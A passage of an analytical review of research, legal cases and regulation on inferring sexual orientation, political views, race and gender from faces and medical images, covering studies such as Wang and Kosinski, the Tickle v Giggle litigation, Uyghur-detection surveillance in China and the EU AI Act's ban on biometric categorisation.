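Both sides are right, but about different uses of the model. It is a poor way to find out whether a particular man is gay, and its list of ten leaves out 61 of the 70 gay men. But a government that wanted a few names to persecute could use it frighteningly well if it was willing to arrest some straight men too.

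But the table may make the model look more dangerous than it would be in practice. Its figures come from men who were openly looking for male partners and had reason to signal their orientation. Gelman and colleagues describe "gaydar" as communication within a minority that often wants to stay inconspicuous to everyone else. Men who are hiding their orientation may avoid the signals the model learned, and they are the people a hostile government would most want to find.

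Kosinski and Wang mistakenly concede that their model, at 91%, does worse than calling everyone straight, which would be right for 93% of people. The 91% is an AUC, which is a different measure from accuracy, and a model that gave everyone the same answer would have an AUC of 50%.

### People left out of the comparison

Wang and Kosinski used only two labels, gay and straight, and left out bisexual people. Sandelson (2018), writing on a London School of Economics blog, objects that they assumed sexual orientation was a fixed secret that a computer could read from someone's jaw line. Gelman and colleagues add that sexual identity, desire and behaviour are separate and often don't match.

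The size of the group depends on how it is defined. In the critics' own survey, about 6% of respondents called themselves homosexual, gay or lesbian, but 10% of the men and 20% of the women reported some sexual or romantic attraction to their own sex. If the category included that 20% of women, the software in the example would be right about half of the women it flagged, instead of 17%. But it would probably be worse at identifying this wider group, because many of those women may look and dress like the straight women it learned to distinguish from lesbians.

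Kosinski and Wang say that leaving out bisexual people doesn't invalidate their results. That is true for the comparison they made, but the omission limits what the results show. Their model can often tell which of two people is gay when exactly one of them is, but nobody has shown that it could sensibly classify a bisexual woman.

GLAAD, an American gay rights organisation, said that "Technology cannot identify someone's sexual orientation", according to Stanford CIS, an internet law centre. This is fair as a statement about one individual, since even the best reported accuracy leaves too many mistakes, but it is wrong about groups, because Leuner and Dawei Wang both found statistical differences between photographs of gay and straight people.

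### Political orientation

Kosinski (2021) applied the same method to politics in *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, using profile pictures of 1,085,795 people from a dating website and Facebook. He again measured accuracy on pairs, this time by how often the algorithm could tell which person was liberal and which was conservative. Because older people, men and white people are more often conservative in the United States, he repeated the test with pairs matched on age, gender and ethnicity.

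| Sample | All pairs | Same age, gender and ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| Dating website, US | 72% | 68% |
| Dating website, Canada | 71% | 68% |
| Dating website, UK | 70% | 65% |
| Facebook, US | 73% | 71% |

People doing the same task are right about 55% of the time. Predictions from a 100-question personality test were right for 66% of the Facebook pairs. A model trained on American daters was also 67% to 71% accurate on the other samples, so the differences weren't limited to one group of users.

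Matching only roughly removed the most obvious explanation, because software assigned everyone to one of four ethnicities, and two people classified as white could still have had quite different backgrounds. The pairs were also easier to tell apart than people in real life, because Kosinski excluded the dating site users, around half of the total, who had chosen an answer such as "centrist", "libertarian" or "don't know". He included Facebook users only if their stated views agreed with their answers to two questions about voting.

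Kosinski tried to find out what the model had used. Head direction alone gave 58% accuracy, facial expression gave 57%, and glasses and facial hair helped hardly at all. Together these features reached 59%, well short of the model's 73%. He didn't conclude that liberals and conservatives are born with different faces, and said better measurements of expression and other passing features might explain all of the model's accuracy. *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, a later study, noted that no one had yet mapped which parts of a picture such software relied on.

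### Faces without make-up or expression

To take away people's control over their appearance, Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2023), in *Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation from images*, used photographs of 591 people from a study at a private American university. Each person wore a black T-shirt, removed jewellery, shaved, wiped off all make-up and had their hair pulled back. Participants sat against a plain background, breathed out slowly and relaxed their faces before looking straight at the camera.

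After the researchers removed the influence of age, gender and ethnicity, the software's predictions had a correlation of 0.22 with people's own answers on a scale from conservative to liberal. A correlation of 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. The predictions therefore account for roughly 5% of the variation in political views (0.22 squared is about 0.05). By the conversion Kosinski and colleagues use to compare studies, a correlation of 0.22 corresponds to classifying about 63% of pairs correctly, compared with 72% for uncontrolled pictures.

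The effect is small, but it is hard to attribute to grooming. A map of the parts of the picture that mattered to the prediction highlighted the eyes, eyebrows, nose and mouth, and almost none of the hair or background. The only measured feature clearly related to politics was the size of the lower face, which was slightly larger in conservatives.

The result for human judges is much weaker than the paper's abstract implies. The abstract gives their correlation as 0.21, nearly the same as the software's, but a single person's judgement had a correlation of 0.02, which is no better than guessing. The researchers averaged the ratings of different numbers of people, and 0.21 is the highest of the 15 results. It comes from only 145 faces, with 11 raters per face. With 13 raters per face and 59 faces, the correlation was again 0.02.

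Kosinski and colleagues also ran the software on official portraits of 3,401 politicians from the United States, Britain and Canada. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.13 with party, equivalent to sorting about 57% of pairs correctly. This was a hard test because most of the politicians were much older than the students, and many were smiling. The result is therefore unlikely to be an accident of the original sample, but the software is almost useless for predicting any one politician's party.

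The researchers suggest three ways a face and political views might become connected. People may treat someone with a large jaw as dominant until he becomes dominant. Genes or childhood conditions could influence both looks and politics. Or a way of life may leave traces on the skin. The researchers tested none of these. Ancestry is another possible explanation. Most of the analysis classified people only as "Caucasian" or not, and families of Irish, Italian or Scandinavian descent may differ a little on average in both looks and politics. In that case, the software would have detected family background rather than a direct link between facial features and political views.

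### Personality, pay and the charge of physiognomy

Physiognomy is the practice of judging people's character from their faces. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call it junk science with roots in antiquity that people revive in each era using the newest methods, and they regard studies like Kosinski's as the latest revival. They had already criticised two researchers in China who reported that software could identify criminals from identity photographs with nearly 90% accuracy. They say Kosinski later claimed that AI would soon measure intelligence and criminal inclinations from faces too.

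The charge is so serious because of its history. Leuner recounts that in 1937 zoologists at Stellenbosch University measured the bodies of 133 "coloured" men. That work helped establish "coloured" people as a separate racial group, to which the apartheid state later applied its laws.

A correlation can be real even if it is associated with discredited ideas. The criticism is fairest when someone treats a weak average difference as knowledge about an individual, or assumes that the difference must come from biology. Kosinski sometimes avoids the first mistake in his warnings about privacy, but he came close to the second when he discussed hormones.

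Research on personality has since moved into economics. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) used software to score 96,000 people with business degrees on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, based on their LinkedIn photographs. The scores predicted the rank of each person's business school and their pay, seniority and later promotions. In the 2026 version, Guenzel and colleagues report that the scores predict about as much as race, attractiveness or educational background, and are only weakly related to test results.

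The association between photographs and pay deserves to be taken seriously because it is based on so many careers, but the scores may not measure personality. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can your face predict your salary?*, the researchers considered genes, hormones, how others treat people and how people present themselves as possible links between face and character. But if recruiters simply preferred a certain kind of face, graduates with that face would earn more. Software that gave the face a high score for conscientiousness would then predict their pay, even if they were no more conscientious than anyone else.

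Critics have concentrated on the software. Briefly's *AI face analysis used to predict MBA pay, researchers claim* reports that the software comes from a 2020 paper on a list of about two dozen "ML-laundered" works, old ideas that machine learning has made to look respectable. Guenzel and colleagues themselves warn that companies increasingly use face analysis to screen people, which raises concerns about discrimination and personal autonomy. An employer who used the scores because they predict success could end up rewarding whatever preferences had produced that success.

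### Race in X-rays

A chest X-ray has none of the camera angles, filters or make-up found in selfies, and doctors know of no sign in it of a patient's race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to predict race from medical images. They used nine image collections, four from Emory University in Atlanta and five public ones, covering chests, breasts, hands and spines. The labels were the patients' own reports of their race.

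The table compares the networks with simpler models that received only facts about the patient.

| What the model received | AUC |
|---|---|
| X-ray | 91–99% |
| CT scan of the chest | 87–96% |
| Mammogram | 81% |
| Age, sex, disease and body build | 64–65% |
| Breast density and age | 61% |
| Diagnoses | 52–61% |
| Body-mass index | 55% |

The models remained accurate on X-rays and scans from hospitals that had supplied no training data. The lowest X-ray score equals the best result from the face studies, the 91% that Wang and Kosinski's model reached for men with five photographs each. The patients identified their own race, so observers' stereotypes can't have produced the agreement between the labels and the models' predictions. *Reading Race* (2021), an earlier version of the study, called self-reported race "trivially predictable" from the pixels.

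Gichoya and colleagues then tested the simple explanations. Black patients have denser bones on average, so the researchers removed the bone density information, and the AUC for Black patients stayed at about 95%. Some diseases are more common in one group than another, but the networks did just as well with patients whose X-rays showed no disease. Comparing only people of similar build made no difference.

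Next they degraded the images. One filter removed fine detail and left the broad shapes, while another left only edges and texture. Networks trained on the second kind of image kept most of their accuracy even when a person could no longer make out any anatomy. When an X-ray was cut into nine squares, using just one was usually almost as accurate as using the whole image. Shrinking images below 160 pixels a side reduced accuracy, but results were still better than chance at four by four pixels.

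The information therefore seems to be spread through the whole image rather than confined to one bone or one corner of the film, and the researchers couldn't say what it was.

Differences in equipment might explain the results. If one hospital treats mostly Black patients and has an older machine, a network could learn to recognise the machine. Gichoya and colleagues got similar results when they trained networks on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation. But technicians adjust exposure and position for each patient, even on the same machine, and staff may use a portable scanner for patients too ill to stand. These small differences could still contribute.

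Heart ultrasounds give more reason for caution. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) studied more than half a million ultrasound videos from two Californian health systems and found that other differences between patients affect AI predictions of demographics. Suppose that 60% of a hospital's Black heart patients are under 60, but only 40% of its white ones. Given pairs of one Black and one white patient, a network that could detect only whether someone was under 60 would correctly rank which was more likely to be Black in 60% of them, from age alone.

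Confounders of this sort could plausibly produce an AUC of 60% or 65%, but they are much less likely to produce the 95% that Gichoya and colleagues found for chest X-rays, where age, sex, disease and build together predicted race with an AUC of only 65%. An earlier study of 1,296 chest X-rays found an AUC of 66% for race. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that its training method caused the low figure, but they couldn't check because they didn't have access to the images.

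These results don't require race to be a biological essence. Gichoya and colleagues define it as a social, political and legal construct, and see no conflict with their findings. Americans who call themselves Black tend to share some ancestry, and perhaps some living conditions, and either might leave traces in the body. A network can learn those traces along with the American practice of classifying people by them. In Brazil, where people with similar ancestry may call themselves white, brown or black, the same network would still apply American categories. To show that a racial category is itself fixed and visible, researchers would have to find a sign that identifies the same people as members everywhere the category is used.

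It would be just as careless to assume that an image contains only what people can see in it. For American patients, X-rays clearly allow self-reported race to be predicted much more accurately than human performance suggested. Before these experiments, a doctor might have said that nobody could tell a patient's race from an X-ray, which would have been a description only of human ability.

This matters in hospitals because diagnostic software receives the same X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier work in which such software wrongly classified Black patients as healthy more often than white patients, and women more often than men. A network could use race to make a diagnosis even if nobody had given it racial labels, and a radiologist who checked the X-ray would have no way to notice.

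## Cases from use, interviews with those classified, and legal rules

Documented cases are the best way to find out how people act on the software's answers, which accuracy tests don't cover. A case can establish that a harm happened and how, but not how often such harms happen, because most cases come to light only when somebody complains or a document leaks.

### One selfie, two judgements

Giggle for Girls was an Australian social media app for women. To join, a user uploaded a selfie, and software from an outside company, Kairos, classified the face as female or male. Roxanne Tickle, a trans woman, joined in February 2021. Later that year she found that she could no longer post or comment, and she sued the company and its founder, Sall Grover, for discrimination.

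In *Tickle v Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd (No 2)*, the trial judge, Bromwich (2024), found that the software had let Tickle in. Grover also reviewed the selfies of people the software had admitted, and she probably didn't reach Tickle's until around September. She decided that the picture showed a man and blocked the account. Grover didn't remember doing this, so the finding that she did rests partly on her description of what she usually did.

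| Who or what supplied the category | Category |
|---|---|
| Tickle herself | Woman |
| Her updated birth certificate | Female |
| Kairos's software, from the selfie | Female |
| Grover, from the same selfie | Male |
| Her registration at birth | Male |

Grover considers someone a woman only if their sex at birth was female. By that standard, the software misclassified Tickle, though its result matched her identity and current birth certificate. The software used only her face. It would probably have rejected a bearded trans man, even though he would be female by Grover's standard.

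The software supposedly detected gender with 94% accuracy. Grover said she chose that level because it kept out most men without rejecting too many women who had sent poor selfies. Customers can't normally choose a classifier's accuracy, but they can often set the confidence score it must reach before it gives an answer, so the 94% may have been a confidence threshold.

Even if 94% was the true accuracy, the way staff checked the results would have hidden most of the errors. If 800 women and 200 men applied and the software classified 94% of each group correctly, it would admit 12 men and reject 48 women. Staff looked at the people the app admitted, so they could have found the 12 men. They weren't notified about the people it rejected, who saw only a message asking them to try again. A rejected woman could email the company, but Grover testified that staff routinely deleted emails or left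 them unread because so many were abusive. Nobody knows how many women the app wrongly rejected, and none of them appears in the case.

Bromwich dismissed the claim of direct discrimination because Grover had probably blocked Tickle for looking male in the selfie, not for being trans. He upheld a claim of indirect discrimination because the app had required users to look like cisgender women, which put trans women at a disadvantage. LSJ, an Australian lawyers' magazine, quotes him as saying that ignorance of Tickle's gender identity was "no defence" to that claim. He awarded her 10,000 Australian dollars.

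Both sides appealed. In May 2026, three judges went further than Bromwich in *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (Perry, Abraham and Kennett, 2026). The official summary of their ruling, also titled *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (Federal Court of Australia, 2026), explains that Australian law defines gender identity to include a person's gender-related appearance. Grover and the company had therefore discriminated directly against Tickle when they excluded her because of how she looked in the selfie, and again when they refused to readmit her. The judges raised the award to 20,000 dollars, partly because of Grover's conduct.

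On 10 September 2026 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal. It saw "no reason to doubt" the lower court's reading of the exception Grover had relied on, which covers measures that promote equality between men and women. *Routine name check of transgender person unlawful* (2026), a post on the legal blog Law and Religion Australia whose author thinks the ruling was wrong, points out that such a refusal sets no precedent. But the May judgment still binds individual Federal Court judges and the lower federal courts.

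The judges' reasoning doesn't seem to depend on a human having made the decision. If Kairos's software had rejected Tickle because of her face and Giggle had stood by the result, she could presumably have brought much the same claim. None of the judges had to decide whether software can recognise gender, or whether a company may use it for that purpose.

### Uyghur detection in China

The Uyghurs are a largely Muslim people of about 11 million, most of them in the Xinjiang region of western China. The Chinese government has held hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs and others in camps. Its police have bought software meant to identify Uyghurs by their faces. The evidence for this comes from purchase documents, product pages, a test report and one police database, which don't all establish the same thing.

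The evidence from China is clearest about what the police wanted. Healy (2021), in *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China*, presented findings to a London tribunal from IPVM, an American research and media organisation that covers the surveillance industry. A 2017 draft of a police standard for face recognition included "Ethnicity recognition: (Uyghur/Non-Uyghur)". The police never published that draft, and their published standards include "ethnicity" without naming a group. However, tenders from cities in Guangxi and Jiangsu, both far from Xinjiang, specifically named Uyghurs.

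Manufacturers advertised the features police were asking for. In 2019 IPVM found a page on the Chinese website of Hikvision, the world's largest maker of surveillance cameras, for a camera that could analyse a person's sex, ethnicity ("such as Uyghurs, Han") and skin colour, and whether they wore glasses or had a beard. Hikvision claimed accuracy of at least 90%, but deleted the page after IPVM asked about it. A single figure for all these features is a poor measure of accuracy on any one of them, since glasses are much easier to detect than ethnicity. Western companies used similar language. An investigation published in Fortune (2025) found that Dell and a Chinese surveillance firm had promoted a laptop with "all-race recognition" in 2019.

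IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) describes a confidential report from January 2018 that was publicly available on Huawei's website. Huawei had tested face recognition software from Megvii, another Chinese company, on its own equipment and recorded that a "Uyghur alarm" had passed. Huawei replied that this was only a test and that nobody had used the function in the real world. Megvii said it didn't design its products to target ethnic groups. The test checked whether the two companies' products worked together, so the pass shows that the alarm ran, but not how often it picked out the right people.

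The best evidence of actual use comes from a New York Times investigation of April 2019, which Best Practice AI's *The Chinese government is profiling a Muslim minority group* reproduces at length. The newspaper examined a police database from Sanmenxia, a city in central China. In about a month, software from the company Yitu tried to identify passers-by more than 500,000 times. Each record had a field named "rec_uygur" alongside fields for gender and sunglasses, and the software marked 2,834 records as Uyghur.

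These figures show that the police used the software on a large scale, but not that it worked. Nobody has published how many of the 2,834 records really showed Uyghurs. The table covers two possibilities, both assuming exactly 500,000 scans and software that flags 90% of the Uyghurs it scans.

| | 500 scans of Uyghurs | 2,500 scans of Uyghurs |
|---|---|---|
| Marked Uyghur, correctly | 450 | 2,250 |
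| Marked Uyghur, wrongly | 2,384 | 584 |
| Share of marks that are correct | 16% | 79% |
| Overall accuracy | 99.5% | 99.8% |

Overall accuracy is above 99% in both columns, even though most of the marks in the first are wrong. One county in Guizhou asked for software that could recognise Uyghurs from identity photographs with more than 97% accuracy. A program that never marked anyone would meet that target in a place with few Uyghurs, unless the police tested it on a more balanced set of pictures. Two people with direct knowledge of the systems told the Times that accuracy often depended on lighting and camera position.

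The software can work to some extent. The Times reported that Uyghurs often look different from the Han majority and more like people from Central Asia, which makes them easier for software to single out. Chinese identity cards also state the holder's ethnicity, so the category has an official boundary. But many Kazakhs and other minorities in China also look Central Asian, and a system with only two categories has to classify them as one or the other. A 2018 patent application from Huawei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences had only "Han" and "Uyghur". According to Healy, software from another manufacturer, Tiandy, offered "yellow", "black", "white" and "the Uyghurs", a list that mixes racial categories with an ethnic group.

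Hikvision has repeatedly denied that it still sells ethnicity detection. In 2020 it told a Danish newspaper that it had removed the function through a software update, according to a statement that IPVM obtained. The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* reports that a county in Hainan specified Hikvision equipment with Uyghur detection in a $6 million contract from December 2022. In October 2023, Rollet and Kashga reported in *China* that an online guide for Hikvision's programmers still listed the question "are they an ethnic minority". The company deleted the entry when IPVM asked about it.

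The following month, in *IMPORTANT* (2023), a letter to business partners, Hikvision stated that none of its products included ethnic recognition. The company was responding to an inquiry about a university project whose features included alerts about "ethnic minority students" during the fasting month. Hikvision confirmed that a subsidiary was the main contractor, but said that the two sides had dropped those features before the work began. Neither the contract nor the programmer's guide proves that anyone switched the function on, but together they make it hard to accept that the company had removed every trace of it by 2020.

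A correct facial classification can do more harm than a wrong one, although most complaints concern errors. Healy describes police software from the manufacturer Dahua that offered "real-time Uyghur warnings", which could send officers a report whenever a camera classed someone as Uyghur. A Uyghur whom the camera missed would be safer than one it recognised, so better training data would make the software more dangerous to Uyghurs. A Han man whom it misclassified might be able to clear up the mistake by showing his identity card.

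### A discount for women in Berlin

On 18 March 2019, Germany's Equal Pay Day, Berlin's public transport company, BVG, used gender recognition to sell women a day ticket for €5.50 instead of €7. The 21% discount matched the gap between men's and women's average pay (CityLab, 2019).

Only one of the machines selling the ticket used gender recognition, according to two advertising awards, Effie and Cannes Lions. Effie describes it as an extra machine and says the ticket was also available from all of BVG's ordinary ones. Cannes Lions puts the number of ordinary machines at more than 600 and places the special one at Alexanderplatz station. The campaign's own description, in Ads of the World's *Equal Pay Day FrauenTicket Machine* (2019), says the machine "attempted to assess" whether passengers qualified.

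A woman whom the camera classified as a man would have lost €1.50, which she could have avoided by using an ordinary machine. She might still have minded being told in a busy station that she didn't look like a woman. No count of such mistakes seems to exist, so the case is evidence of what a well-meant system can do to someone, but not of how many people had trouble with this one. The discount didn't require the camera, since BVG could sell the same ticket from hundreds of machines that didn't scan faces.

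### What trans people and the wider public object to

In May 2017, the software running an advertising screen at a Norwegian pizza restaurant crashed and displayed its code. Customers discovered that a camera was guessing their gender, and that this was why the screen showed some of them salad and others meat. Three researchers who had been asking trans people about this technology wrote about the incident in Scientific American.

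Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham (2018), in *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism*, interviewed 13 transgender and gender-nonconforming people, three of whom designed technology themselves. Their views of automatic gender recognition were overwhelmingly negative. They doubted that software could recognise something as subjective as gender, and they worried about their privacy and the harm of a wrong answer. More accurate software would give fewer wrong answers, but it wouldn't help someone who doesn't want a shop to record their gender at all, and it might reveal that someone is trans when they haven't told others.

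With only 13 interviews, the study can't show what share of trans people hold these views. It is better evidence of the kinds of harm that designers may overlook. Hamidi and his co-authors add that people who don't fit male or female stereotypes already suffer when others misread them. Errors by a machine would add to the many they already face from people.

Someone who asks a machine to classify them might welcome the answer. A trans woman sending a photograph with a job application may want to know how strangers will see her, and the German hiring experiment suggests that this could affect her chances. For that purpose, the right category to infer is the one strangers would ascribe to her. Unlike a passenger at a ticket barrier, she can also ignore the answer.

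Gender recognition software misclassifies trans people far more often than other people, but errors are not close to certain. In the 2019 test with Instagram hashtags, commercial services classified most of the trans women and trans men correctly, and Kairos's software classed Tickle as a woman. *Computers are binary, people are not*, an article from EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, goes further than the interviews support when it says gender recognition is "almost guaranteed to misgender trans people". The claim is better supported for non-binary people, because software with only two labels can't classify them correctly.

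Engelmann, Ullstein and colleagues asked 3,745 members of the public which inferences they would accept from software that analysed portraits either to choose advertisements or to help decide whom to hire (*What People Think AI Should Infer From Faces*, 2022). Participants rejected inferences about trustworthiness and likeability in both settings. They accepted inferences about gender and skin colour for advertising, but not for hiring.

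Participants also explained their answers in writing, and the researchers found two main kinds of reason. Some concerned evidence, meaning whether a face contains enough information to support the inference, and others concerned consequences, such as whether the inference would help or harm someone. Participants' different answers about advertising and hiring suggest that consequences mattered a lot, because a face contains the same information in both cases. Most participants presumably had little experience of strangers getting their gender wrong. Majority approval of gender recognition in advertising doesn't resolve the objections of the minority who would receive most of the wrong labels.

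### What companies withdrew and what they still sell

In February 2020 Google told developers that its Cloud Vision service would stop labelling people in pictures "man" or "woman" and would use "person" instead. Google's stated reason, Business Insider reported at the time, was that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance". This is right in that appearance can't establish an individual's gender with certainty, but it is too strong as a statistical claim, because software's labels match how most people describe their own gender. Google also cited its principle of avoiding unfair bias, which is a better justification because the errors are heavily concentrated in particular groups.

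Microsoft followed in June 2022, announcing that its Face service would no longer estimate gender, age, emotion, facial hair or make-up. New customers lost these functions at once and existing customers a year later, though Microsoft kept them for some accessibility uses, such as an app that describes scenes to blind people. Its reasons differed from Google's. Microsoft said that experts don't agree on what an emotion is and that customers could use predictions of personal attributes to stereotype people or deny them services, a risk that would remain even if the predictions were perfect.

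Amazon has kept gender in its Rekognition service, along with an estimated age range. It recommends that developers use the male or female label for statistics about groups, but not for decisions that affect someone's rights, privacy or access to services. In the hashtag test, Amazon's software was right about 99.4% of pictures tagged #woman and 95.4% of those tagged #man. In a crowd of 500 women and 500 men, those rates would produce a count of 520 women, which is close enough for many purposes. Amazon's advice is sensible, but it isn't binding, and the software returns the same labels to customers who ignore it.

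Face++ still offers gender classification, and anyone can run the *deepface* library on their own computer, where no company can switch it off. General-purpose models can also classify gender. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a gender for every face in Elobaid's test, so a developer who lost the "woman" label in Google's older image service can get it by asking Gemini instead. Refusals depend on the model and the wording of the request, so they are a less dependable safeguard than removing the function.

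### What the EU bans

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, prohibits some kinds of facial classification, treats others as high-risk, and mostly requires that people be told when the rest are used.

The prohibition is in Article 5(1)(g) and has applied since 2 February 2025. It forbids anyone to sell or use a system that categorises people individually, on the basis of their biometric data, to infer any of the following:

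- race
- political opinions
- trade union membership
- religious or philosophical beliefs
- sex life or sexual orientation

Biometric data here means data that software derives from someone's body or behaviour, such as facial measurements. A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban applies regardless of accuracy, so software that guessed people's politics from their faces would be illegal whether it was right 57% or 99% of the time. The list of traits includes both those that observers often agree about, such as race, and those that leave little or no trace in a face. Lawmakers seem to have chosen the traits mainly for the harm that can follow when others learn or assume them. A rule based on harm fits the evidence from China better than one based on accuracy would.

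The EU's ban on biometric categorisation doesn't list gender, age or disability. Most of the traits it does list come from the EU's data protection law, which gives special protection to information about race, beliefs, sexual orientation and a few other matters, but not to sex or age. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a wider ban on categorisation by sensitive characteristics, including gender, but the final text, negotiated with national governments, left gender out. The omission of age is easier to explain, because banning age estimation would have stopped shops and websites from using it to protect children.

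Several kinds of system fall outside the ban, including those that label or filter lawfully acquired biometric datasets. A developer may therefore label faces by race to check whether a training set is balanced, as FairFace's creators did. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines on the prohibitions, from February 2025, give the related example of sorting patients' images by skin or eye colour to help diagnose cancer.

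The same clause of the Act mentions "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Read alone, those words could exempt police who sort people on the street by race. The Act's introductory notes suggest a narrower meaning, because their example is sorting lawfully held images by hair or eye colour. A court would probably prefer the narrower reading, because the broad one would remove much of the protection in policing, where people need it most.

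The ban also covers only systems that categorise people "individually", which the guidelines explain excludes a system that categorises a whole group without singling anyone out. The Act's definition of biometric categorisation leaves out features that are a necessary technical part of another commercial service, such as a shop's tool for trying on glasses on screen. Because the ban concerns biometric data, it might not cover software that inferred someone's religion from a headscarf, though it would cover software that made the same guess from a face.

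Systems that the Act permits may still count as high-risk, including those that use biometric data to categorise people by "sensitive or protected attributes". High-risk status brings duties to manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep records and allow for human oversight. It is uncertain whether gender counts as a sensitive or protected attribute. Sex is a protected characteristic in EU equality law, but the Act's introductory notes refer only to characteristics that data protection law singles out, and sex isn't one of them.

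The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which came into force a few days earlier, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for biometric categorisation and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices. The delay didn't lift the ban in Article 5.

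In an EU country, a police camera that flagged Uyghurs would very probably be illegal, although the Act doesn't control what Chinese companies sell in China. The ban wouldn't cover the app that screened Tickle's selfie or the Berlin ticket machine, because both inferred gender. Their operators would generally have to tell people that the software was classifying them, as would the owner of a pizza restaurant with a screen like the Norwegian one. Someone the software misclassified would have to rely on other laws, such as those against sex discrimination, much as Tickle did in Australia.

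## Trials of alternatives to identity labels

An organisation that stops recording race or gender can still treat people unequally, and outsiders will find it harder to notice. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. COMPAS didn't use race as an input. The reporters could compare the groups only because the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, had recorded each defendant's race. When Hanna and colleagues contacted one of the reporters in 2019, he said he didn't know how the county had classified people.

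Benthall and Haynes see a dilemma for designers of such systems. Software that ignores race will learn and repeat the inequality in its data, but software that takes race into account, even to make its results fairer, treats racial labels as facts about people and may help to entrench the categories.

### Groups inferred from segregation

Benthall and Haynes propose finding groups in the data instead of naming them in advance. A researcher divides a city into small areas and records yes-or-no facts about each resident that affect how others assign race, such as features of appearance (perhaps taken from photographs), social class and national origin. The researcher adds these up to get a profile of each area, then uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted combination of facts that varies most between areas. Each resident gets a score on that combination,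 and a cut-off divides residents into groups. The researcher can then check whether, for example, a lending program treats the groups differently.

The table shows an invented city with four areas and three facts about each resident.

| Area | Dark skin | Parents born abroad | Rents home |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 20% | 80% |
| Second | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| Third | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Fourth | 20% | 30% | 20% |

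In this city, dark-skinned residents are more likely to rent, while the share of residents with parents born abroad hardly varies. The method gives a weight of about 0.81 to dark skin, 0.58 to renting and almost nothing to the parents' birthplace. A dark-skinned tenant therefore scores 1.39, a dark-skinned homeowner 0.81, a light-skinned tenant 0.58 and a light-skinned homeowner 0. A cut-off of 0.7 divides people by skin colour alone. Lowering it to 0.5 puts light-skinned tenants in the same group as dark-skinned residents. Someone still has to choose which facts to use and where to set the cut-off, and both choices affect who belongs to which group.

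Benthall and Haynes had not built or tested the method. They suggest checking whether its groups match people's ascribed or self-identified race, but that would require collecting the labels they hoped to avoid. They think a mismatch could also be informative, because it might reveal discrimination against a group nobody has named.

Hanna and colleagues agree with most of this diagnosis but want to keep using race. They think replacing it with something similar sidesteps the problem, because people sort one another by race and institutions act on it. Groups based on where people live may not suit a study of courts, schools or employers. The public would probably read the new groups as races anyway, much as customers of DNA-testing companies read genetic ancestry as race despite geneticists' warnings.

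These objections seem right for most kinds of discrimination. To find out whether police officers stop black drivers more often, a researcher needs a record of how the officers perceive the drivers' race, and housing data is a poor substitute. The inferred groups might be more useful for studying local services, where segregation is part of the problem.

### A third gender category

The obvious fix for software with only two gender labels is to add a third. In *Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images*, Wu, Protopapas and colleagues (2020) tried this with about 2,000 pictures of 67 public figures from a Wikipedia list of people with non-binary genders. They added pictures of men and women, trained several networks to choose among three labels, and combined the networks' outputs.

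| Classifier | Men | Women | Non-binary people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels | 87.9% | 85.8% | 0% | 51.7% |
| Three labels | 90.0% | 88.7% | 92.0% | 90.4% |

In the table, the software recognises non-binary people from photographs slightly better than it recognises women, but the test may have been far too easy. There were about 30 pictures of each non-binary person, and Wu and colleagues describe how they divided the pictures between training and testing without mentioning whether they kept each person's pictures together. If they didn't, the network could have scored well by recognising individuals.

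The choice of people is also a problem. The three people Wu and colleagues show as examples are all drag performers, whose stage make-up is not typical of non-binary people. Keyes, who reviewed earlier gender recognition papers, told the technology news site VentureBeat that using celebrities was like fixing bias against women by adding only women with pigtails.

Even if the 92% were accurate, it would overstate how reliable the "non-binary" labels would be on a street, where non-binary people are a much smaller share of the crowd than the 40% in the test pictures. The classifier got 80 of the 750 pictures of men and women wrong. If half of those errors were "non-binary" labels, about 5% of men and women would be mislabeled that way. In a crowd of 1,000 people that included 10 non-binary people, the software would correctly label about 9 of them but would also label about 53 men and women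 "non-binary", so only about 15% of those labels would be right.

Keyes also objected that non-binary people don't form a third type between men and women, since they look and live in many different ways. Better data might reduce the problem with celebrities, but non-binary people would still have no common appearance. It also wouldn't answer Keyes's objection to assigning people a gender without their consent. Keyes called a "trans-inclusive" system that does this a contradiction in terms, and warned that it would mainly make surveillance look more acceptable.

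### Asking the people in the pictures

Sony's AI research division asked people to describe themselves for the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a collection of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature, describes the collection.

Participants reported their pronouns, age, ancestry, nationality, skin tone and hair, among other things. They could choose more than one pronoun from "she", "he", "they" and "ze", or decline to answer. The researchers asked for pronouns because people usually make them public, whereas gender identity can be sensitive. They asked for ancestry by world region because racial categories differ between countries. They also collected information on disability, pregnancy, height and weight, but published this only as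 totals.

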